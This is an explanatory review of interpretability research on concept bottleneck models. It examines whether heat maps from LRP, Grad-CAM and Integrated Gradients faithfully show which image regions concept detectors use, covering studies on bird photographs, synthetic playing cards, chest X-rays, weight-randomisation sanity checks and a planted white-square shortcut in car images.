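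However, similar maps don't prove that the detectors use the same evidence. Furby's thesis gives an example from an ordinary classifier and a photograph of people in canoes with a bridge behind them. When he applied a single LRP rule to every layer, the maps for "canoe" and "suspension bridge" were the same. When he used different rules for different layers, the bridge counted for "suspension bridge" and the people in canoes counted against it. The bird maps also used mixed rules, so the choice of rule is less likely to explain their similarity. But their first seven convolutional layers used the same rule that had produced the identical maps.

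In the 2023 paper, the team also measured the distance from each map's strongest pixel to the position that CUB's annotators had marked for the body part. With LRP, the distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A random point in such an image is about 114 pixels from the centre on average, so for a bird part near the middle, the LRP maps were barely more accurate than a random guess. The plain gradient did about as well as LRP, while the average distance for Integrated Gradients was about a third larger. All three methods explained the same detectors, so some of the distance must come from the method. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Huang and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark in 2024.

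Furby and colleagues suspected the class-level labels, which give every mallard the same concepts even though males and females look quite different. They proposed trying a synthetic dataset in which every label would be correct.

### Playing cards

They built one the following year. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, generated pictures of three playing cards on a random background. Each card is a concept, and the class is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker, such as "pair" or "flush". A card labelled as present is always visible. The model was an ordinary CBM with no changes to its architecture or training, and the data came in three versions of 10,000 images each:

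- In "random cards", the generator drew three cards from the full pack of 52, so no card predicted another.
- In "poker cards", it balanced the six hand ranks, which made some cards appear together more often. Only 48 combinations make a straight flush, for example, and they had to fill 1,166 training images.
- In "class-level poker cards", every hand of a given rank consisted of the same three cards, and only 11 different cards appeared at all.

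To score the maps, Furby and colleagues divided the positive relevance on the card the concept refers to by the positive relevance on all three cards. An even spread would give 33 per cent. For random cards and poker cards, most concepts reached 70 to 80 per cent, and the strongest values lay on the printed symbols. The baseline, a network with the same layout but no concept training, stayed between 30 and 40 per cent.

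With the random cards, unlike the bird photographs, it is possible to work out which region a concept detector must use without looking at its map. The models trained on these cards judged 99.9 per cent of concepts correctly, or about one mistake in every 28 pictures, whereas always answering "absent" would score 94 per cent. The other two cards and the background give almost no information about whether the jack of spades is present, so a detector this accurate must use the jack of spades itself. A faithful map must therefore highlight that card, and the LRP maps did. However, between 20 and 30 per cent of the positive relevance fell on cards that carried almost no information, which reflects either an error in the map or an influence that did not help the detector.

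Integrated Gradients usually highlighted the right card too. In one case, a variant that averages squared maps highlighted a different card for "king of hearts", while LRP highlighted the king.

With class-level poker cards, only a small share of the relevance for most concepts fell on the concept's own card. The detectors were still at least 99.98 per cent accurate. Every label was also still correct, so wrong labels can't have caused the low share.

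### Why the model need not tell the Two of Hearts from the Four

The full list of class-level hands is short enough to work through.

| Hand | Cards in every picture of it |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ |

Furby and colleagues explain the result with the Two, Three and Four of Hearts, which they describe as always appearing together. That is true of the Two and the Four. The Three also turns up in the straight, and the thesis corrects the example. The training penalty for concept $k$ was

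$$L_k = -\sum_n \Big[c_k^{(n)}\log p_k^{(n)} + \big(1-c_k^{(n)}\big)\log\big(1-p_k^{(n)}\big)\Big]$$

where $c_k^{(n)}$ is 1 if picture $n$ contains the card and 0 if not, and $p_k^{(n)}$ is the probability the detector gives. For the Two and the Four of Hearts, $c_k^{(n)}$ is the same in all 7,000 training pictures, so the two penalties are the same function. A "Two of Hearts" detector that responds only to the Four gets exactly the penalty of one that responds to the Two. So does a detector that responds to either card, or to the whole hand. Nothing in training favours the detector that a person would want.

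The concepts "four of clubs" and "four of spades" did put most of their relevance on the right card. Furby and colleagues attribute this to the variety of other cards that appear with them. The Four of Clubs appears with two other fours in one hand and with the Three of Hearts and Five of Diamonds in another. The two hands have no other card in common, so no other single card could reliably indicate that the Four of Clubs was present.

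That can't be the whole explanation, because the same holds for the Four of Diamonds, the Three of Hearts and the Five of Diamonds, and none of these was among the concepts with a high share. With only six hands, a detector can also recognise the hand from its most distinctive card and infer which other cards are present, much as a bird detector can recognise the species and infer its leg colour. The maps for the pair are consistent with this. The Five of Clubs is the only card that occurs in no other hand, and the maps for "five of diamonds" and "ten of hearts" highlighted it as well. "Five of clubs" had a high share of relevance on its own card, but Furby and colleagues don't count it as a success, since the detector may have learned to spot the pair rather than the card.

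This can happen even when two concepts sometimes appear apart. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), generated pictures of simple 3D shapes and controlled how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together. They tested the detectors on pictures in which the two shapes were unrelated. The torus detector stayed accurate throughout. The icosphere detector got worse once the correlation reached about 0.9, where 1 means always together, and its decline began at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the torus detector was right 99.5 per cent of the time and the icosphere detector 43 per cent, which is worse than chance.

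Models seem to learn whichever shape is easier and use it for both names, though not always. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, detection of both fell, to 66 and 78 per cent. Detection of shapes outside the pair could fall too. Cylinder detection dropped to 81 per cent when cubes always appeared with cones, and to 77 per cent when they always appeared with toruses, probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned.

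An ordinary test would miss all this because the test images normally have the same correlations as the training images. Heidemann and colleagues therefore suggest comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain just one. In CUB, the gap was widest for the most strongly correlated pairs, such as a blue forehead with a blue crown, or yellow underparts with a yellow belly.

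Giving extra weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised icosphere accuracy from 72 to 81 per cent at a correlation of 0.94. But the method needs such pictures, and in the class-level cards no picture has the Two of Hearts without the Four.

### Chest X-rays

For a test on real images, Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 findings such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the team counted uncertain findings as present, so some labels were wrong. The detectors were right only about 75 per cent of the time. The team made the maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and compared them with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around the findings.

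In the sample maps, the highlighted areas for fluid around the lung and for collapsed lung tissue lay within the outlines. The map for an enlarged heart covered part of its outline, and the one for "support devices", such as pacemakers, missed its outline. The model had scored support devices at 0.21, meaning absent, so that map is little evidence of what the detector uses when it does find a device.

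Even for the best X-ray concepts, just under 40 per cent of positive relevance fell inside the outlines, averaged over the test images. This isn't comparable with the 70 to 80 per cent for playing cards, because the card figure leaves out the background and the X-ray figure counts the entire image. The X-ray figure also depends on the size of the outline. If relevance were spread evenly over the image, an outline covering 30 per cent of the image would contain 30 per cent of the relevance. Almost the same proportion of negative relevance fell inside the outlines, which is another reason not to conclude much from the figure.

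Furby and colleagues compared maps from X-ray data with its original instance-level labels and from class-level versions of the same data. They made the class-level versions by keeping only the most common combination of three, four or five findings, so that those findings always occurred together. The maps for different findings then became nearly identical, and so did the scores. In one X-ray, "lung opacity", "pleural effusion" and "support devices" scored 0.867, 0.864 and 0.868. With the instance-level labels, the maps differed clearly between findings.

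The thesis reports best averages of 20 to 30 per cent for the class-level versions. But for "lung opacity", the class-level model did better than the instance-level one. Furby and colleagues explain that if every detector uses the same patch of lung, the concept whose outline happens to contain that patch will look well grounded.

### Maps, detectors or labels

LRP and Integrated Gradients both found the right playing card in most cases, and for random cards the detectors' accuracy confirms that it was the right one. If the map methods were simply unsuited to CBMs, they should have failed here too, so the broad form of the 2021 suspicion looks wrong. Particular maps can still mislead, as the canoe and the king of hearts show, and large, separate cards are surely easier to pick out than a sparrow's leg.

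The cards also count against the idea that CBMs cannot learn grounded concepts. An unmodified one did, given the right data.

The remaining explanation is the labels, and the evidence for it is fairly good. When Furby and colleagues made the concepts occur together, the relevance moved away from the correct card, and the X-ray maps merged. The CUB detectors are therefore probably ungrounded because they learned features that predicted the labels. Saralajew and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026 without gradient maps, finding that class-level labels led detectors to use the bird's head instead of other parts.

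Furby and colleagues say that grounded concepts require accurate labels and varied combinations. Their card experiments support the second requirement much better than the first, because they didn't test wrong labels with varied combinations. The class-level version also had 11 concepts while the others had 52, so it differed from them in more than one way. The card results apply to birds only by analogy, since CUB meets neither requirement and nobody in these studies fixed one problem and redrew the maps.

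More maps would not have settled the remaining doubts. In the class-level straight flush, the Two and the Four of Hearts predict each other perfectly, so the detector could be accurate using either card or both, and there is nothing to check the map against. To find out, one would have to cover the Two and see whether the score fell. Heidemann and colleagues ran this kind of test on a CUB photograph. They erased the bill, and the model still scored the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. Two of the three scores stayed high even after they removed the whole head.

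## Scoring heat maps against annotated parts

Heidemann and colleagues erased the bill in one photograph, and Margeloiu and colleagues printed maps for a handful. So few pictures can't show how often a detector's map misses its part, and whoever picks them can make a model look better or worse than it is. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, raised this objection about prototypes and used a count instead. In every test photograph of a prototype's species, they drew a box 72 pixels wide around the highest point of the prototype's map and listed the annotated body parts inside. A prototype passed if the same part was in the box in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. In the network of Chen and colleagues, only 15 to 32 per cent of prototypes passed, depending on the backbone, the part of the model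 that turns a photograph into a feature map.

This test only checks whether a prototype stays on one part, because prototypes have no names. A CBM unit's map can be compared with the part the unit is named after.

### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made that comparison for concepts about bird parts in CUB. They first crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, because the parts of a small bird lie too close together to tell apart. Then they make a map for the concept, enlarge it to the size of the photograph, find its highest point and centre a box 90 pixels square on it. If the annotated part lies inside the box, the map scores 1 for that photograph, and otherwise 0. The concept trustworthiness score is the average:

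$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbb{1}\{g_c(x)\subseteq r_c(x)\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $I_c$ is the set of photographs that contain concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ is the box and $g_c(x)$ is the annotated part. CUB marks each part with a single point, so a photograph counts as a hit if that point falls in the box. Each concept counts equally, however rare it is. If one concept has hits in 300 of 1,000 photographs and another in 9 of 10, the score is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6.

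For existing CBMs, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, because it gave the best results of the related methods they tried. Some of their percentages are below. The post-hoc CBM builds its detectors from concept activation vectors (CAVs) in an already trained network. The last three backbones are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and mix information between them at every layer.

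| Backbone | Standard CBM | Post-hoc CBM | Huang and colleagues' model, basic | The same model, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 | 34.1 | 44.6 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 70.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 65.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 16.2 | 34.7 | 47.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 10.7 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
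| Swin-S | 11.7 | 12.7 | 30.2 | 42.4 |

The low figures are hard to judge without a score for random guessing, which the published results don't include. The formula works for any image size, but these backbones normally take images 224 pixels square. Assuming that size, a box centred on a random pixel contains a point near the middle of the image $90^2/224^2$, or 16 per cent, of the time, and a point in the very corner 4 per cent of the time. If the parts were spread evenly over the image, the average would be about 13 per cent.

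On the three transformers, the standard CBM's maps did about as well as random boxes. On the convolutional networks, they did only slightly better than chance. Species accuracy does not reflect this weakness, since the standard CBM with the lowest map score, on Swin-S, was also the most accurate at naming the bird (81.5 per cent).

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the concepts in a standard CBM are untrustworthy, which is a little stronger than the score of 22.6 supports. That score could mean that every concept hits in about a fifth of its photographs, or that about a fifth of the concepts always hit and the rest never do.

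The test is also lenient. Ninety pixels is 40 per cent of the picture's width, so a box centred on the eye will often include the bill, forehead and throat too. A "forehead colour" unit that relied entirely on the bill could get a perfect score. A unit that recognises the species by its head could also get one on any concept that names a part of the head, much as "lung opacity" looked well grounded on the X-rays.

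### Is the map wrong, or the detector?

The paper's opening example is a unit for "grey forehead" in a standard CBM. Its Grad-CAM map is brightest on the bird's underside. When Huang and colleagues removed the head from the picture, the unit's probability fell from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent. Here both the map and the edit suggest that the unit hardly depends on the forehead, though the edit doesn't show that it uses the underside.

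Nearly all the photographs used to compute the score have a heat map but no edited version, so a miss could mean either that the detector uses the wrong region or that it uses the right region and the map highlights the wrong one.

A rough calculation shows how badly a low score separates the two. Let $g$ be the share of cases in which the detector uses the named part, and $f$ the share in which the map correctly shows what the detector uses. Suppose the two are independent, and that whenever either fails, the box lands at random and hits with probability $h = 0.13$. Then

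$$S = gf + (1 - gf)\,h$$

and the ResNet-18 score of 0.226 gives $gf \approx 0.11$. That fits perfect maps of detectors that are grounded 11 per cent of the time. It fits perfectly grounded detectors with maps that are right 11 per cent of the time equally well, and it fits 33 per cent for both. Scoring more photographs would pin down the product more precisely without separating the factors.

On DenseNet-121, the post-hoc CBM scored 46.4 and the standard CBM 24.6, both with Grad-CAM++ maps. Unless Grad-CAM++ happens to suit one model's detectors better, the difference comes from the detectors, so the map method can't fully explain the standard CBM's low score.

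The map method is a more plausible cause of poor localization on transformers. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged Grad-CAM maps of two transformer-based CBMs unreliable because they failed to locate concepts even when the predictions were correct. But the full model of Huang and colleagues, whose maps don't come from Grad-CAM, also scores about 22 points lower on transformers than on convolutional networks. Some of the drop probably comes from the transformers themselves, which have more opportunity to move information away from its original location.

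The clearest evidence against the detectors comes from a model that needs no map method. Saralajew and colleagues built detectors whose scores they could trace exactly to one small patch of the photograph, so any misplaced patch is an error in the detector rather than in a map. With class-level labels, the patch lay near the right part in 80 per cent of cases for head concepts and 18 per cent for body concepts. A standard CBM is a different network, but it learns from the same labels.

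### Overlap measures and the size of the map

The trustworthiness score uses only the map's highest point. A map that covers the whole bird but is slightly stronger on the wing scores the same as one confined to the wing, and a peak that misses the wing by a few pixels is penalized as much as one on a branch.

If someone has outlined the part, a researcher can compare areas instead. The map first has to become a region, for example by keeping every pixel above half its maximum. Call that region $B$ and the outlined part $M$. The two standard measures are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient:

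$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|B \cap M|}{|B| + |M|}$$

Dice adds little to IoU because it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks two maps of the same part in the same order as IoU does. Two other measures divide the overlap by only one of the areas. Coverage, $|B \cap M|/|M|$, is the share of the part that the map region covers. Zhang and colleagues introduced Compact IoU, $|B \cap M|/|B|$, which is the share of the map region that lies on the part.

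Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels and the wing takes up 100 of them.

| Map region | Pixels in region | Pixels on wing | Coverage | IoU | Dice | Compact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spot on the wing | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Blob over wing and body | 400 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Whole picture | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

A map that highlights everything gets a perfect coverage score. IoU penalizes such a map, but it still ranks the blob above the spot, even though three quarters of the blob misses the wing and the spot lies entirely on it. Compact IoU ranks the spot higher, but it can reward maps that are too small, since a single pixel anywhere on the wing would score 1. Reporting coverage and Compact IoU together shows whether a model's maps have become more accurate or only changed size.

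Another way to account for size is to use a measure that compares the map with a featureless one. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, divided the average map value near CUB's part points by the average over the rest of the bird, so an even spread gives 1. Their maps were for species, not concepts. For two versions of a vision transformer, gradient-weighted maps scored 1.13 and 1.22, only slightly above 1, and 69 and 61 per cent of the total map value lay on the background. They also used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the map's values would have to move to match the part positions, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. They think no single measure captures how good a map is, so they combined these with tests that mask parts of the image.

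### Training a model to put its evidence in the right place

Huang and colleagues suspect that standard CBMs score badly because they average the last feature map over all positions before predicting any concept, which mixes the evidence from different places. Their model instead has 2,000 prototypes, and it scores a concept by a weighted sum of the prototypes' best matches. To make the concept's map, they average the similarity maps of its ten most heavily weighted prototypes.

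The full model adds three training penalties:

- One makes the similarities between positions in the last feature map match those in an early layer, where each position still depends mostly on the pixels beneath it.
- Another flips or rotates the photograph and penalises the network if its feature map doesn't flip or rotate in the same way.
- The last finds the centre of each concept's map, pulls together the centres for concepts about the same part, and pushes apart those for different parts.

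The standard CBM averages 18.9 over the eight backbones, the basic prototype model 40.7 and the full model 59.1. More than half of the gain comes with the switch to prototypes. That switch changed the maps as well as the detectors, because the older models were scored on Grad-CAM++ maps and the prototype model on its own maps. The table therefore can't show how much of those 22 points comes from better grounded detectors.

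The penalty on the map centres brought the largest further gain, about 10 points. It acts directly on the maps being tested, but training never used the part positions, so this isn't quite training the model for the test. Because the penalty doesn't specify where the wing is, it also can't ensure that each map lands on the right part. In the playing-card data where the Two and the Four of Hearts always appear together, it would push the two maps onto different places, but the penalty would be just as low if they were swapped. The map also shows only ten of the 2,000 prototypes, and the others can still contribute to the score from elsewhere in the picture.

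To check the detectors without using maps, Huang and colleagues blacked out the region belonging to each of ten groups of concepts and measured concept accuracy again. The basic and full models were about equally accurate on intact photographs. With the regions blacked out, the full model's accuracy fell significantly, and they take this to mean that more of its concepts depend on the right region. This is better evidence than the maps because it measures the detector's behaviour. A control that blacked out an equally large patch elsewhere on the bird would make it stronger. The test also compares the full model only with the basic prototype model, so it doesn't settle the doubt about the first 22 points.

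A more direct approach is to give the model some part positions during training. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each attribute to one body part and penalises the model when its attention for that part is centred away from the annotated point. With positions for well under 1 per cent of the training photographs, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with positions for all of them. Classification accuracy hardly changed with the number of annotations, so a developer could not have used it to tell whether the model pointed at the right parts.

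The SL-CBM model of Zhang and colleagues produces a map for each concept as part of its normal computation, and is trained with a penalty that favours sparse maps. They tested it on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs with outlines for 18 attributes, such as horns and tails. SL-CBM had a higher Compact IoU than CSS, an earlier CBM on the same backbone (44.6 against 39.3 per cent), but a slightly lower IoU (16.2 against 17.1) and Dice coefficient (24.4 against 25.8). Zhang and colleagues conclude that SL-CBM surpasses the other models when scored against the outlines. For concept maps, this is true only on Compact IoU, which favours small regions, as does the training penalty. The comparison again used Grad-CAM maps for the older models and SL-CBM's own maps for SL-CBM.

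SL-CBM's maps also do not fully account for its concept scores. The model combines the maps with a summary of the entire image, so evidence can affect a score without passing through the maps. The scores themselves may have improved, since correcting them helped SL-CBM classify birds but made the two rival models worse. This result is evidence about how the class predictor uses the scores, but it does not show which pixels the scores depend on.

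Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, trained on the heat map itself. Their model is "label-free", meaning that no person labels the concepts. A language model lists concepts such as "black beak", and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, estimates which patches of a photograph fit each one. With this guidance, the model learns one prototype per concept, and the prototype's similarity to each patch gives a target map $M_k$ for concept $k$. A penalty then pulls the concept's Grad-CAM map $V_k$, before its final ReLU, towards the target:

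$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V_k \,\|\, M_k\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, after a softmax has turned both maps into distributions. Jeon and colleagues then used Grad-CAM to evaluate the result, so the model had trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measured. They also took the quality of the explanations into account when choosing their own model's settings, but chose the rival models' settings by accuracy alone.

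On 300 annotated CUB photographs, coverage rose from 37.6 per cent for the better of two earlier label-free models to 51.2 per cent, while IoU rose only from 28.3 to 29.7. Larger map regions could explain the difference. If the averages came from a single picture, the region would have grown from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the area of the part's box, and the share of it inside the box would have fallen from 53 to 42 per cent. Larger regions don't account for all the gains, however. In a separate test on all of CUB with human concept labels, IoU rose from 29.7 to 35.4, and on photographs of cars it rose from 18 to 30.

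These gains should extend to the detector as well, because the model computes its concept scores with a linear layer on the averaged feature map. The Grad-CAM values before the ReLU are therefore an exact breakdown of the score, and moving the map also moves the positions from which the score is computed. But the penalty does not directly control what those positions respond to, so a position over the wing may still respond to the head.

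Jeon and colleagues tested this by blacking out the annotated box around each part and measuring how much of the concept score remained. On CUB, 79 per cent remained, compared with 87 and 90 per cent for the earlier models. The detectors had therefore come to depend more on the right region, but by much less than the coverage figures suggest. The mismatch is larger on photographs of assorted animals, where coverage rose from 41 to 70 per cent but the share of the score remaining after deletion fell only from 94 to 88 per cent. Some of the remaining score may be legitimate, for instance if one wing is blacked out and the other is still visible. But judging by the published averages, a typical CUB concept score fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68, which is still above the 0.5 threshold the model uses to count a concept as present.

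## Whether a heat map reflects the model

Either the detector or the method that drew the map can cause a low location score. One way to test the method alone is to scramble the network's learned weights and draw the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't have been showing what the network had learned.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests of this kind on image classifiers. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer that produces the class scores down towards the pixels, and redrew the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception-v3, the network Koh and colleagues used for birds. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others as trained. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained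 a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so it has learned nothing about what distinguishes a handwritten zero from other digits.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Guided backpropagation marked most of a digit as positive evidence even for the network trained on shuffled labels.

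In Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a junco, a small sparrow-like bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but its positive and negative values were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed value, agreement with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but much of it remained when they ranked them by absolute value.

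Both methods multiply something by the pixel's value, which explains why the bird stays visible. If a bright feather has the value 0.9, a dark one next to it has 0.1, and random weights give each a gradient of either +1 or −1, the products are ±0.9 and ±0.1. In absolute values, the bright feather is always nine times stronger. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's pattern into the map whatever the weights are. Displaying Integrated Gradients in absolute values, as is common for photographs, therefore discards much of the information in the map that comes from the network.

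### Maps that look like outlines

An edge detector is a program that marks abrupt changes of brightness in a picture, with no network and no training. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees a wing outlined in bright lines may well conclude that the classifier uses the wing, although an edge detector would have drawn the same lines.

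They traced the likeness to convolution itself, using a network with one kernel of 3 by 3 weights, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the kernel's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets its input through and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of even sky, all nine neighbouring ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Along the edge of a wing some are on and some are off, and the gradient changes from pixel to pixel. This happens with random weights too. The derivation covers a single layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar holds for deep networks.

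A map can look like an edge drawing and still depend on the network. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can resemble the output of an edge detector. But in a test on 100 photographs, the correlation between maps made before and after fully randomising the network was only 0.278, and the regions they selected had an intersection over union of 0.042.

Furby and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM for the chest X-rays, so the method's failure is directly relevant to their maps. However, the maps did respond to training, because they changed with the kind of label, and an edge detector's output would not have. So the broad position of the bright area, which comes from the Grad-CAM factor, is more believable than the fine anatomical lines inside it.

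### How much a pass or a failure means

The tests assume that a random network and a trained one should produce different maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that whether they do depends on the task. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a good map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else to respond to.

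They therefore built tasks in which the right map would be distinctive. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from a fixed group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached a test accuracy of about 77 per cent. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps of an untrained network covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation passes this test, as does the plain gradient.

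This evidence also relies on judging example maps by eye, but the relevant half of each image was known in advance. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reasonably concludes that a failure on one task does not show that a method ignores the weights in general. Most CUB photographs show one bird near the middle, so they are more like the digits than the pairs. A map that covers the whole bird could look much the same after the weights are randomised for that reason alone. Pictures with two birds would make a better test.

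The measure of similarity matters too. Adebayo and colleagues partly relied on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.04 and a constant of 0.0009, the factor is then 0.011, so the index treats the patches as having almost nothing in common. A noisy method gets an excellent result whether or not it reflects the network, and plain gradient maps are noisy.

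Other measures err in the opposite direction. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, because any two of them point in roughly the same direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between one kind of map before and after full randomisation was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. But the strongest tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

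Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly in the weight test. Randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers as they were, and if those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above can't either. Strongly active channels also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two groups of channels are the same size, and every activation in one is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer also carry the signal past it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of that network, the class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

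This argument may also partly explain why heat maps for different concepts look alike. In a typical concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concept units share every layer except the last, so going from "brown crown" to "pointed wings" replaces only the final weights, much as the first stage of the weight test does. The two maps should then have the same pattern with some signs reversed, which is what Furby and colleagues found on CUB with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Trained weights aren't random draws, however, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't apply here.

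Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph one after another and measured how far the prediction fell. Over 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So a method that fails the weight test can be better than one that passes at finding the parts of an image that a trained network's prediction depends on. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring has problems too, but it tests the network that people will use. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

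These checks are easy to pass. Gupta and Arora made gradient times input and LRP pass by adding a competition between classes, in which a pixel keeps its value only if that value is more extreme for the chosen class than for any other. In a random network with 1,000 classes, this seldom happens, so the map is almost blank and looks very different from the original. The weight test in *Playing the network backward* (2026) assigns a similarity of zero to any map that is constant over the image, so a completely blank map gets a perfect result. A program that coloured the pixels at random would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

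### A white square on the cars

A better test would use a network that is known to rely on one particular spot. To make one, Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from cars, using 300 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. He put a white square, five pixels wide, in the top-left corner of every car image in the training set and left the cat images unchanged. He then counted how many heat maps had their highest point in that corner.

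| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squares | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Squares on cars | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Squares on cars | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

A white square has sharp edges, so an edge detector would probably have marked it in every picture. But neither method put its peak there for the network trained without squares, which barely used them (its accuracy on clean images was 86.5 per cent). For the other network, both methods nearly always put their peak in the square's corner, which makes up only 2.4 per cent of the picture. The fall in accuracy from 98 to 63 per cent independently confirms that this network relied on the square, so both maps were right about the region for marked images.

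The figures for clean images are harder to interpret because the corner contains nothing to find. A bright corner can still be correct, because an empty corner is presumably evidence for "cat" to this network. The score can therefore depend on those pixels even if they show only sky, and the gradient measures how the score would change if the pixels changed. A viewer would be wrong to take brightness to mean that the network found something there. The same mistake is possible with a concept detector, where a bright wing on the map for "striped wing" may mark where stripes are missing.

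Birchfield concludes from the 92 and 56 per cent figures that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy when the trigger isn't visible, because averaging the gradients over a whole channel smooths out noise. The figures don't establish this, because nobody measured how much the score of each clean image depended on the corner compared with the rest of the picture. With cats and cars in equal numbers, always answering "cat" would be right half the time, so a network that is right 63 per cent of the time must be using information from the rest of some pictures. For those pictures, a peak on the car could be faithful to the model. Grad-CAM also gives each channel one weight for the entire grid, so its bright corner might reflect what the channel usually does more than what affected the score for this photograph.

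Grad-CAM was more useful here for finding shortcuts, though. A person looking at one clean photograph would have missed the corner 44 per cent of the time with the plain gradient and 8 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM. This shortcut was also very easy to spot, because it had sharp edges, stayed in the same position and did not overlap the car. A bird's head would probably be harder to spot, because it moves from photograph to photograph and is attached to the wing.

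### Different behaviour behind the same value

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a map made with Integrated Gradients to predict how a small change in the image would affect the score can be no better than guessing. For example, the map may give the leg a large positive value for "leg colour: yellow" even when a slightly yellower leg would not raise the score further.

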